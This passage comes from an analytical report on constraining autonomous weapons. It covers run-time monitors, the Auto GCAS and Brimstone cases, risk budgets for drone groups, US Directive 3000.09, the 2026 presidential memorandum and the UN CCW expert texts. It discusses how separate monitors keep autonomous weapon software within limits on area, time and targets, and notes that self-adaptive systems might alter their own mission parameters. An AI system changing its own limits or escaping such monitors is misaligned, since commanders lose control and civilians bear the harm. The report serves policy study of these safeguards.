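ASTM allows the monitor and the recovery function to use only data that has passed the required checks. The monitor can check a position meaningfully by comparing satellite and inertial navigation, which measure it in different ways, and by rejecting impossible jumps, such as a move of 5 km in one second by an aircraft flying at 250 m/s. It can check the time by comparing two clocks, and the number of missiles fired is a simple count.

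The monitor has no independent measurement to check a classifier's score against. Engineers could add a second classifier, but it would be as hard to verify as the first, and the two might make the same mistakes if trained on similar images.

The monitor can still check simpler facts, such as whether the object is transmitting on a listed frequency or is longer than a bus. These checks narrow the target profile but don't establish whether the object belongs to the class. Even a perfect monitor that only enforces the threshold would leave the 0.8 expected wrong engagements in the table unchanged, so a better monitor doesn't justify a larger engagement area.

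### Overriding fighter pilots

The US Air Force has used its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to override fighter pilots since 2014. The system projects the aircraft's recovery path over a stored terrain map. If the path, with a safety buffer, would touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

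Hobbs and colleagues describe how the automatic recovery system saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. He passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, but he could not respond. At the third call the system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

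Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Neither page is dated, so the counts may come from different times. Both organisations helped develop the system and may be biased in its favour, but a jet's recovery from a dive with an unconscious pilot is fairly easy to verify. The laboratory also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. That seems to be an estimate from past accidents, since Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, say the designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of historical incidents.

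Preventing collisions was only the third priority. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, lists the design criteria in order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot from performing the mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

This order affected the whole design. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and pilots can switch it off. To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, researchers asked them to fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers then set the system to act no earlier than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust.

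There was some disagreement over whether the pilot or the system should have the final say. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory, the test team at first let pilots always override the system, but changed its position after extensive testing and discussions with F-22 pilots. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless require that pilots be able to interrupt the maneuver.

For limits on force, the second and third priorities should swap places. No pilot is on board to judge that a limit is mistaken, and failing to block an attack could kill civilians, which is worse than blocking one unnecessarily. When a supporting subsystem fails, Auto GCAS stops intervening and leaves the aircraft to the pilot. A weapon monitor must instead keep the weapon locked, because if it stopped intervening, the planner it is supposed to restrain would control the weapon.

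"Do no harm" should remain the first priority when the monitor controls the flight itself. Cutting the engine to keep a loaded aircraft inside a fence may drop it on a village.

### Brimstone

The British Brimstone missile combined these kinds of limits in a fielded weapon in 2005. Mulholland (2006) explains how it works in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*. Before launch, the aircraft gives the missile a target position, the distances at which to start and stop searching, a self-destruct distance and an attack mode. When it reaches the start distance, the missile scans the ground with radar. Its software looks for armored vehicles, including tanks, personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defense vehicles. If the missile finds none before the search ends, it flies on and destroys itself. CSIS describes the programmed search area as a kill box.

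Brimstone's time limit is a limit on distance, which works because the missile cannot slow down and wait. At an assumed 400 m/s, a self-destruct distance of 12 km ends the flight after 30 seconds. A loitering munition can circle within 12 km of its launch point for hours, so it also needs a timer.

The missile's short search exposes it to few look-alikes. If a missile searched 2 square kilometres with the same density of look-alikes and the same 2% false-alarm rate as in the example, it would examine 0.1 look-alikes on average, and about one missile in 500 would attack the wrong object. The four aircraft in the example, with no arrivals, average 0.6 wrong engagements per mission.

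The Royal Air Force fired 22 missiles in its 2005 trials, and 21 hit. With so few shots, the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 77% to almost 100%. The hit rate also doesn't measure how often the missile would target a civilian vehicle. Measuring that requires tests with many civilian vehicles present.

Brimstone's radar profile did not satisfy all rules of engagement, which are a military force's own orders on when its members may fire and can be stricter than the law. After experience in Afghanistan, the Royal Air Force introduced a laser-guided version in 2008 so that a person could mark the vehicle to hit. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), the manufacturer's datasheet, advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement".

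The datasheet doesn't specify which rules made the difference, but the likely reason is that a profile for armored vehicles cannot show whose vehicle it is or who is standing beside it. A smaller search area would reduce both risks but not remove them. The newer missile can still search by itself, since MBDA lists fire-and-forget as one of its three modes. The choice of mode therefore depends on the mission and its rules.

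Think Defence reports that on 19 October 2026 the British defense ministry said clearances were in place supporting the use of Brimstone 3 on the Protector drone. These clearances do not by themselves mean the Royal Air Force will let the missile choose targets when the drone is out of contact.

### When each aircraft obeys and the group does not

A group of aircraft can exceed the risk the commander approved even if every monitor works. If four aircraft each search a quarter of the area and no vehicles enter, each has a 14% chance of at least one wrong engagement, as in the table, but the group has a 45% chance. A commander who applies the 14% from a test report to the whole group underestimates the risk by a factor of about three.

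Setting the limit for the whole group and dividing it among the aircraft is safer. If the commander accepts a 15% chance for the whole mission, each aircraft's share is about 4%. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, each aircraft can examine two look-alikes, which corresponds to searching 40 square kilometres of the engagement area. The group can search only 160 of the 600 square kilometres, unless the commander raises the threshold or accepts more risk.

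Dividing the cap so that each aircraft gets one engagement is simpler but wastes attacks. If five radars are scattered at random over four equal sectors, each aircraft has a 24% chance of finding its own sector empty, while an aircraft with three radars in its sector is still allowed only one attack. If the aircraft all search the whole area and each picks one of the five radars at random, their four attacks hit about three different radars on average, and the other attack falls on a radar that has already been hit.

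The missiles in a Brimstone salvo receive different instructions before launch to deal with this. In an attack on a column, each missile attacks a different vehicle based on its position, such as the first, third or fifth. According to Army Technology, onboard algorithms also reduce the chance of two missiles hitting the same target. Numbering works well for a column on a road, but four aircraft searching separately for scattered trucks would have no common way to tell which truck is the third.

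Monitors can also interfere with each other. Two aircraft on opposite sides of a forbidden zone may both turn away from it correctly but into the path of other aircraft. The US Air Force encountered a related problem, since pulling up to avoid a hill doesn't help if another jet is directly above. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a combined system that avoids both the ground and other aircraft.

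Attacks by several aircraft can have a combined effect that doesn't show up in any one aircraft's data. Suppose four roads lead out of a town, and a radar is parked beside each. The commander has accepted that one strike may block one road for a day. Four aircraft each attack one radar, inside the area, before 13:50, with a correct identification and one engagement used. Each aircraft's monitor permits its attack, but together the strikes block all four roads, and ambulances can no longer leave the town. To prevent this without communication between the aircraft, the commander has to notice the risk to the roads before launch and forbid attacks beside at least one of them.

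## What military policy and international texts require

The law of armed conflict requires a commander to consider the effect on ambulances before letting four autonomous drones block every road out of a town. It does not specifically require the commander to set a boundary, a deadline or a list of permitted targets. Two texts come closer to requiring these limits. One is an internal order of the US Department of Defense, and the other is a set of elements for a possible international agreement, which a UN expert group adopted in September 2026.

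### Directive 3000.09

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of US Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive's guidelines aimed to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements rarer and less harmful.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (effective 25 January 2023) adds geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" to the original time limit. A system that cannot get further input from its operator must end any engagement that would break one of these limits. It does not have to end the mission, so an aircraft that gives up on a truck-mounted radar because the truck is about to leave the area may still attack another radar that it can reach in time.

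The revision was otherwise modest. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of it, had told Breaking Defense in May 2022 that the directive's fundamental approach "remains sound", and the new version does not ban any particular weapon. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system replaces "a human operator" with "an operator", but this changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

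### "Sufficient confidence"

The directive requires testing, training and tactics to provide "sufficient confidence", not certainty, that a weapon will stay within its limits in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. It does not express this confidence as a percentage, but it makes the undersecretary for research responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so figures may exist elsewhere. For weapons that need senior approval, the standard of testing depends on the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, so a large warhead presumably calls for stronger evidence than a small one.

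A required maximum failure rate would largely determine how much testing is needed. If a weapon's cut-off works in all of *n* independent tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p*, where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Sixty flawless tests put the rate below about 5%. If the rate were exactly 5%, at least one of the four aircraft would have a 19% chance of being able to attack after 13:50. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, the figure that the 1996 protocol uses for mines still working after 120 days, testers need about 3,000 flawless tests. Flying that many missions to test a timer is impractical, so most of the evidence has to come from bench tests and simulation, which the directive calls for whenever feasible.

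The directive counts jamming, decoys, degraded communications and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a weapon that strays under jamming by pointing to unusual conditions. But minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The glossary expressly rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything. The department therefore accepts some wrong attacks, as the commander does when he chooses the classifier's medium threshold instead of the high one.

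### "Consistent with commander and operator intentions"

The directive requires the time frame and area to match what the commander and operator intend, but it sets no maximum for either. A commander can comply by having aircraft search 10,000 square kilometres for six hours or 600 square kilometres for 40 minutes. The rule keeps a weapon within its orders, while any caution in the orders themselves has to come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, which the directive separately requires people to follow.

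The commander's intentions can also differ from the parameters loaded on the aircraft. If a technician enters the deadline in the wrong time zone, an aircraft that operates as programmed can still violate the policy. An attack on a civilian weather radar is an "unintended engagement" under the glossary, even inside the area and before the deadline, because the commander did not intend to target it.

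The phrase is less clear when the commander changes his mind. If a ceasefire begins at 13:30, a strike at 13:40 matches his intentions at launch but not at the time of the strike. The directive does not specify which intentions count. If nobody can contact the weapon after launch, only his intentions at launch can affect what it does, so he can account for a ceasefire only by anticipating it when he sets the deadline.

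### Who has to approve the weapon

Aircraft like the four in the example would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the undersecretary for research and engineering at the first review and the undersecretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. At the first review, the officials must verify that the design can keep engagements within the intended time frame and area.

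The exemptions mainly cover semi-autonomous weapons, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attack. Aircraft that hunt radars while out of contact fit neither category. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the general requirement to stay within the intended time frame and area, so it apparently still applies.

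There is no separate rule on target class. The officials check whether the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. An approved weapon needs a new review if its intended targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update it, until 3 September, and requires a review every year. No new version appears to have been made public by late November. The department may have missed the deadline or issued the update without publishing it.

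The memorandum does not mention limits on area, time or targets. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. By that definition, humans cannot control an aircraft that is out of contact, unless the onboard run-time monitor counts as corrective action. A new directive could therefore require a working link for some weapons or accept onboard limits instead, and still be consistent with the memorandum.

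Trump's order also bears on who may set limits. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Earlier in the year, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon evidently does not want suppliers to decide which lawful uses are off limits.

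Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. A Senate bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Defense Department to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department can rewrite the directive by itself, but it would need Congress to change those rules once they are law. The bill also calls for human judgment but doesn't specify what that would involve.

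### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how US forces choose what to attack. The manual is unclassified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new edition and described it in an article that NDTV carried.

A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. Monitoring needs a working link, so the description of AI-initiated systems does not cover aircraft out of contact. Another passage, which does apply to such aircraft, warns that the speed of future warfare and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

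That is a forecast, not permission to field anything, and such a weapon would still need the directive's senior review or a waiver. The manual also has new material on reducing civilian harm. It says that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. When asked about the changes, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be true because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future.

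### The UN text of December 2025

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023, the parties asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft that their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks.

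The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains all the kinds of limit in the commander's order:

| Limit | US directive of 2023 | UN experts' text of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Geographic area that the commander and operator intend | Geographical scope and a defined perimeter |
| Time | Time frame that they intend | Duration |
| Target class | No separate limit, but a substantially different set of targets may need new approval | Types of targets, and use only against military objects |
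| Number of engagements | Not mentioned | Number that the system can undertake autonomously |
| Changes by the system itself | No specific rule | No significant changes to mission parameters without human intervention |
| Shutting down | Ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways | Timely deactivation, a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralization mechanism, or both |

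The UN list is longer but weaker, because it contains measures that states "should" take and the experts had agreed on them only provisionally. The same text also has a firmer rule against using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. The limits in the table are ways of meeting that rule.

The rule on changes to mission parameters leaves open what counts as significant. Suppose a jet loses satellite navigation and its software widens the safety margin inside the geofence from 4.5 to 5.4 km. The software has changed where the jet can fly without human intervention, and the text does not distinguish tightening a limit from relaxing it. A reasonable answer is that the parameter is the rule for widening the margin, not the 4.5 km figure, and people wrote that rule before launch. A classifier that retrains itself in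 flight is a clearer case of significant change, because it could lead the jet to attack objects that nobody had approved, and the text names real-time machine learning.

### What changed before adoption

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

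The chair had to drop some provisions. In a session on 3 September, recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained why he had removed a paragraph on the manufacture of unlawful autonomous weapons. The December version had said that states "shall refrain" from it. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. He also replaced words such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered less ambiguous. In another paragraph, states were no longer asked to ensure that people understand the weapons, only that people can understand them.

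The report also seems to have dropped the ban on a system changing its own mission parameters. At a meeting the following week, France listed limits on such changes and legal reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the report, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States agreed that the group had run out of time to work out when and how states should review modifications.

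Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Panama regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. Neither country, nor France, said that the limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements were missing, though Panama's complaint might cover them. The December version is therefore good evidence of what the experts could provisionally accept, but not of what they adopted.

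### Paragraph 25 and weapons that choose within a class

Paragraph 25 of the final text determines which weapons the other paragraphs cover. Hours before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the group understood a weapon to be autonomous based on what it can do, regardless of what it was built for, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A munition with an autonomous mode would therefore presumably count even on a mission where an operator guides it.

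The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A category or class of targets from which the system itself picks objects does not qualify, so a weapon limited to a target class still counts as autonomous.

The four aircraft in the example therefore count, because their software decides which objects in the area are mobile air-defense radars and which of them to attack. If scouts had found three radars on one road and the commander had sent the aircraft against those three, he would have chosen a specific group. The US directive makes nearly the same distinction. Its glossary includes a particular formation of tanks under "specific target group" but excludes a model of tank.

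Without this clarification, a state could have argued that its commander selects the targets when he orders an attack on "all air-defense radars in this area". Any weapon with a target profile might then have fallen outside the rules.

### Türkiye's reading of paragraph 36D

At the same session, Türkiye said that paragraph 36D does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorized beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". On this reading, an aircraft could choose its own route around a hill or dodge a missile.

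Self-protection might also mean attacking the launcher. Türkiye's reading would not permit this in the example, because it covers only what the commander has authorized, which is attacks on radars. But another commander could authorize self-defense against anything that fires at the aircraft. The limit on target class would then protect far fewer objects, even though the software had not changed any parameter.

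Türkiye added that references to control and human judgment should not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The ICRC's proposed rules would also allow some weapons that nobody can supervise in flight, so this position is less controversial than it may sound. The statement records only Türkiye's understanding, which other states do not have to share.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

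Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to continue work for two years. The expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

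This is more than the previous review conference achieved, which was to give the experts ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and possible measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Many states wanted to go further. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Since the CCW works by consensus, a single objection could have blocked it.

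Russia had set out its position in September. It considers existing law fully applicable to these weapons and sees no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that humans must control them, but wants each state to decide how.

The United States praised the agreed characterization of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on human judgment. It asked for the next stage to last several years, with more sessions per year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The Pentagon already requires limits in time and area, so the United States can hardly object to them in principle. But a treaty would stop it from rewriting or waiving those limits on its own, which may explain part of its opposition to binding rules.

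The ICRC regretted the outcome. Anews quotes its call for a binding instrument that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. The ICRC wants states to act on an October resolution of a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument.

Other counts are lower because they measure a narrower kind of support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its members.

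Treaty supporters disagree about what to do if talks in the CCW continue to stall. Austria argued in September that another mandate only to discuss would not resolve the outstanding issues. South Africa also wanted negotiations but cautioned against moving them outside the CCW. In 2021, Human Rights Watch had proposed a separate process like the ones that produced the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and Israel could not veto a treaty made that way, but it would not bind them unless they joined.

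### What binds a commander today

No treaty in force specifically requires an autonomous drone to have a geofence, a mission timeout or a target class. The general law of armed conflict applies to these weapons as it does to any other. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must follow its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and review new weapons under Article 36. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it. Customary law still binds them, although states disagree about some of its content. Türkiye, for example, does not accept that every "must" in the experts' text reflects settled customary law.

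These general rules can still make limits necessary in practice. If a commander can judge an attack lawful only within a certain area and period, he has to keep the weapon within them or not use it. But the law doesn't set the size of the area or the length of the period, so the commander has to work them out.

The elements the experts adopted in September are not binding, as Panama and Türkiye both pointed out. Under the November mandate, the group must work on an instrument, but armed forces do not have to change anything.

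Directive 3000.09 binds US forces as an internal order. When using autonomous weapons, combatant commanders must follow the directive and the approval each weapon has received. Another state could not enforce the directive, and the Pentagon can change it. If the commander in the example is American, the directive requires weapons that keep their engagements within the 600 square kilometres and 40 minutes he intends. If he serves a country without a similar policy, the 13:50 deadline comes from his own order and whatever the general law requires of him.

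## The argument that limits keep behavior foreseeable

Under the general law, a commander must be able to foresee and limit the effects of an attack before he launches it. This is the main legal argument for giving an area, a deadline and a target class to a drone that nobody can call back. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who plan an attack must be able to anticipate and limit its effects.
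2. Nobody can foresee every choice a complex system will make in an open setting.
3. Limits shrink the set of possible outcomes.
4. A commander can assess the smaller set before launch.
5. Limits therefore make it lawful to leave the choice of individual targets to software.

The ICRC accepts most of this argument. It considers strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings necessary for a commander to assess every possible strike in advance, but it does not say they are sufficient. Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, doubt that limits on the weapon alone would be enough in most combat. They think the law requires human supervision in all but the most static and predictable settings. Neither source therefore supports the argument's conclusion for a drone out of contact unless other conditions also hold.

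### What the law asks people to foresee

The first premise comes from the ban on indiscriminate attacks, which covers any method of attack whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC compares using a weapon that its user cannot understand, predict or explain to firing blind. The law requires less than perfect foresight, and Boulanin and colleagues speak of "reasonable certainty" about the effects.

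The second premise is therefore less of a problem than it sounds. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) notes that people can usually predict a physical process without knowing what each atom does, and can often predict an intelligent system's overall behavior without knowing the steps in between. The commander does not need to know which way an aircraft will fly around a hill, but he does need to know what it will attack, which is one of the choices he cannot foresee.

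Even good foresight would not solve what Boulanin and colleagues call the "numbers" challenge. Whether civilian harm is excessive is a value judgment, and software works with measurements. The commander can make that judgment himself, but only about strikes he has thought of before launch.

### Boundaries and predictions

A limit excludes some outcomes but does not show which of the others will occur. If the engagement area is divided into 600 squares of one square kilometre, and the aircraft make up to four strikes, each in a different square, there are about 5.4 billion possible combinations of squares. Restricting the search to a quarter of the area removes 99.6% of them. About 21 million remain, and the commander still does not know which one to expect.

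He may not need to know which squares the aircraft will choose. If a strike in any square at any minute would be lawful, he has 600 judgments to make instead of 5.4 billion. This shortcut fails when strikes have a combined effect, as when four attacks block all four roads out of a town. Checking every pair of squares would take 179,700 judgments, so his staff have to look for the few combinations that matter.

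Limits can therefore replace a prediction only if every outcome within them is acceptable. Otherwise the commander also needs to know how likely each outcome is, which cannot be learned from the limits. In the earlier example, the share of correct identifications fell from 88% to zero as the radars left, although the limits stayed the same.

Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, partly support the third premise. They note that a machine's hardware and software restrict what it can do, which limits how unpredictable it can be. They count geofences and limits on duration among the measures that reduce risk. They also argue that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under some conditions if its actual impact is negligible. However, they see no clear line between predictable and unpredictable weapons, which would make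 a ban on unpredictable ones hard to enforce.

It also matters which kind of predictability a limit improves. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, asks what predictability means for a military AI system and what level is appropriate for a given use. An anti-vehicle mine that explodes when 150 kg presses on it is technically about as predictable as a weapon can be, but it is operationally unpredictable because nobody knows whether a tank or a school bus will drive over it. Boulanin and colleagues similarly point out that when software follows fixed rules, the consequences of the same output still vary with the surroundings.

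A geofence and a time limit improve only operational predictability. They reduce the number of vehicles the classifier examines, but not its error rate per vehicle. A target profile based on listed radar frequencies, like the Harpy's, improves technical predictability. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) conclude in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that predictability is neither fixed nor universally measurable. It depends partly on the environment and on how well the user understands the system, so the same aircraft could be predictable enough for one commander but not for another.

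*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) raises two objections to relying on limits. The first is that self-adaptive systems may alter their own operating parameters. A separate monitor that the main software cannot change largely solves this for limits on position, time and number of engagements. The second is that evaluators cannot measure what they do not know to measure. A monitor does not help if, for example, the classifier mistakes a type of farm machine for a radar and testers never tried that machine.

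The members of a complex swarm can produce group behavior that nobody programmed. The ICRC also finds it hard to accept that a commander who knew such a swarm's performance only as a probability distribution could reasonably anticipate its effects. Gunners, too, know only roughly where their shells will land, so probability alone cannot be the obstacle. But they can rely on many firings of the same shell, whereas the traffic and enemy decoys that a drone encounters change from one mission to the next.

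### What the commander would have to know

In the example, the commander has to judge 600 square kilometres for 40 minutes. His staff can answer only some of the questions this raises:

| Rule | What he must judge | What staff can find out before launch | What they cannot find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether anything except an enemy radar could trigger a strike | Rough numbers of radars and look-alikes, error rates, known decoys | Which vehicles will arrive later, or whether friendly troops will capture a radar at 13:20 |
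| Proportionality | Expected civilian harm and military advantage wherever a radar might stop | Where people live, which roads and power lines matter, the transports' route | Who will be beside the radar when the missile hits, or whether the transports will turn back |
| Precautions | Whether another weapon, time or target would endanger fewer civilians | Which crewed aircraft are available, when traffic is lightest | Whether a reason to cancel will arise after 13:10 |

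With the medium threshold, the earlier figures gave a 55% chance of at least one wrong engagement. According to the ICRC, activating an autonomous weapon against enemy troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. By that test, the order in the example is probably unlawful under the principle of distinction, even though it limits area, time, target class and number of engagements.

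If the aircraft use the high threshold and search only a quarter of the area, the chance of a wrong strike falls to about 4%. The ICRC does not give a percentage at which a wrong strike becomes reasonable to expect, so lawyers could disagree about whether 4% is high enough. Any radar in the unsearched three-quarters of the area could also still guide missiles at the transports.

The commander also has to know how the weapon detects targets. The ICRC wants users to understand the sensors, the target profile, the risk of malfunction and the effect of enemy countermeasures. It compares this with laser-guided weapons, whose users need to know that smoke can block the beam.

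**Proportionality.** In an invented example, 12,000 people live in the engagement area, 10,800 of them in three villages covering 2 square kilometres each. A warhead whose fragments reach 200 metres endangers about 0.13 square kilometres. A strike would put 2.5 people within reach on average across the whole area, but about 226 in a village and 0.25 in open country, so the average is useless for judging any particular strike.

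Limits help a great deal here. If the villages are circular, the commander can draw a no-strike circle around each, adding 200 metres for fragments and 300 metres for position error. The circles cover about 16 square kilometres, less than 3% of the area, and protect 90% of the residents as long as they stay at home and the position error is no more than 300 metres.

The remaining risk is harder to judge. The figure of 0.25 people is based on crews parking their radars at random, but a crew might park beside a farmhouse for cover. A passing bus could put another 40 people in danger. The commander can foresee that buses will use the road, even though he doesn't know where any of them will be at 13:32. He therefore has to account for them by excluding the road, choosing a time when no buses run, or deciding that the military advantage justifies the risk.

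A fence also does not limit where a strike's indirect effects occur. The ICRC counts all reasonably foreseeable civilian harm, whenever and wherever it occurs. If a commander can reasonably foresee that cutting a power line will leave a hospital 30 km away without electricity the next day, he has to include that harm in his assessment. His staff therefore need to know about infrastructure well beyond the 600 square kilometres.

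The military advantage can change too. If the transports turn back at 13:30, destroying a radar at 13:40 may achieve little. This would not make the original decision unlawful in hindsight, because the proportionality rule depends on what the attacker expected. But if the link had been working, the commander might have had to cancel the remaining strikes.

Before setting limits on an autonomous weapon, the commander has to ask whether he should use it at all. If a crewed aircraft could destroy the radars and break off the attack when a bus appeared, the ICRC says the law may require him to use the aircraft instead. Choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse him from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. He would need a good reason for that choice, such as air defenses too dangerous for a crewed aircraft.

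The law also requires an effective warning if an attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. Warning drivers to stay off the roads from 13:10 to 13:50 would protect them, but the radar crews would also learn when to hide.

The fourth premise therefore holds only in some settings. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a user may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching a profile is a military objective, as with warships and incoming missiles, provided that the nature of these targets will not change during the operation. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and a human supervises almost all of these weapons. That experience is weak evidence that a commander could assess four unsupervised jets over inhabited farmland.

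### Limits in weapons review

Unlike the commander, legal reviewers examine a weapon before anyone knows exactly where it will be used. The ICRC says they must be satisfied that it is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use. Reviewers can identify those circumstances from the limits on the weapon's use.

Suppose testers distinguish five types of terrain, four seasons, three types of weather, day and night, and four levels of jamming and deception. That gives 480 combinations. If the approval covers only desert and open farmland, in summer and by day, 24 remain. As calculated earlier, showing a false-alarm rate below about one in 630 takes 1,900 look-alikes. Testing that many in each combination would take 45,600 look-alikes instead of 912,000, which is still a large trial but one that testers could plan.

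Limits cannot make testing complete. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) argues that conventional testing cannot show that a system will respond appropriately to every possible input, and that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning. UNIDIR (2021) warns that failures in autonomous systems will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A reviewer can therefore approve a stated range of conditions on good evidence, but cannot rule out unexpected behavior within that range.

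An attack can be unlawful even if the weapon has passed review. The reviewer checks whether people can use the weapon lawfully in the expected conditions, but the commander still has to judge whether a particular attack is lawful.

The main objection is that a weapon may pass review with one set of parameters and then be used in war with another. Suppose reviewers approve a drone for 40-minute attacks on radars in the desert, and two years later a commander wants to use it for six hours over farmland. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) warns that events nobody anticipated during design are a particular problem when a system is used in a setting other than the one its designers intended.

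The simplest remedy is conditional approval. Reviewers state the maximum area and duration and the permitted target classes and terrain, and commanders must stay within these limits. This requires few resources, but it depends on staff knowing the conditions and following them under pressure.

Engineers can enforce some of these conditions by locking the approved ranges into the mission-planning software. If the approved maximum is 60 minutes, the software will not accept a six-hour mission. A lock on duration and area is easy to build and test, but software cannot confirm that a field is empty. At most, it could reject an area that overlaps a town on a stored map. The lock should also cover combinations of duration and area. If testers tried large areas only for short periods and small areas only for long ones, separate limits would allow a large area for a long period, which nobody had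 tested. If a commander can override the lock in an emergency, its main remaining use is to record the override.

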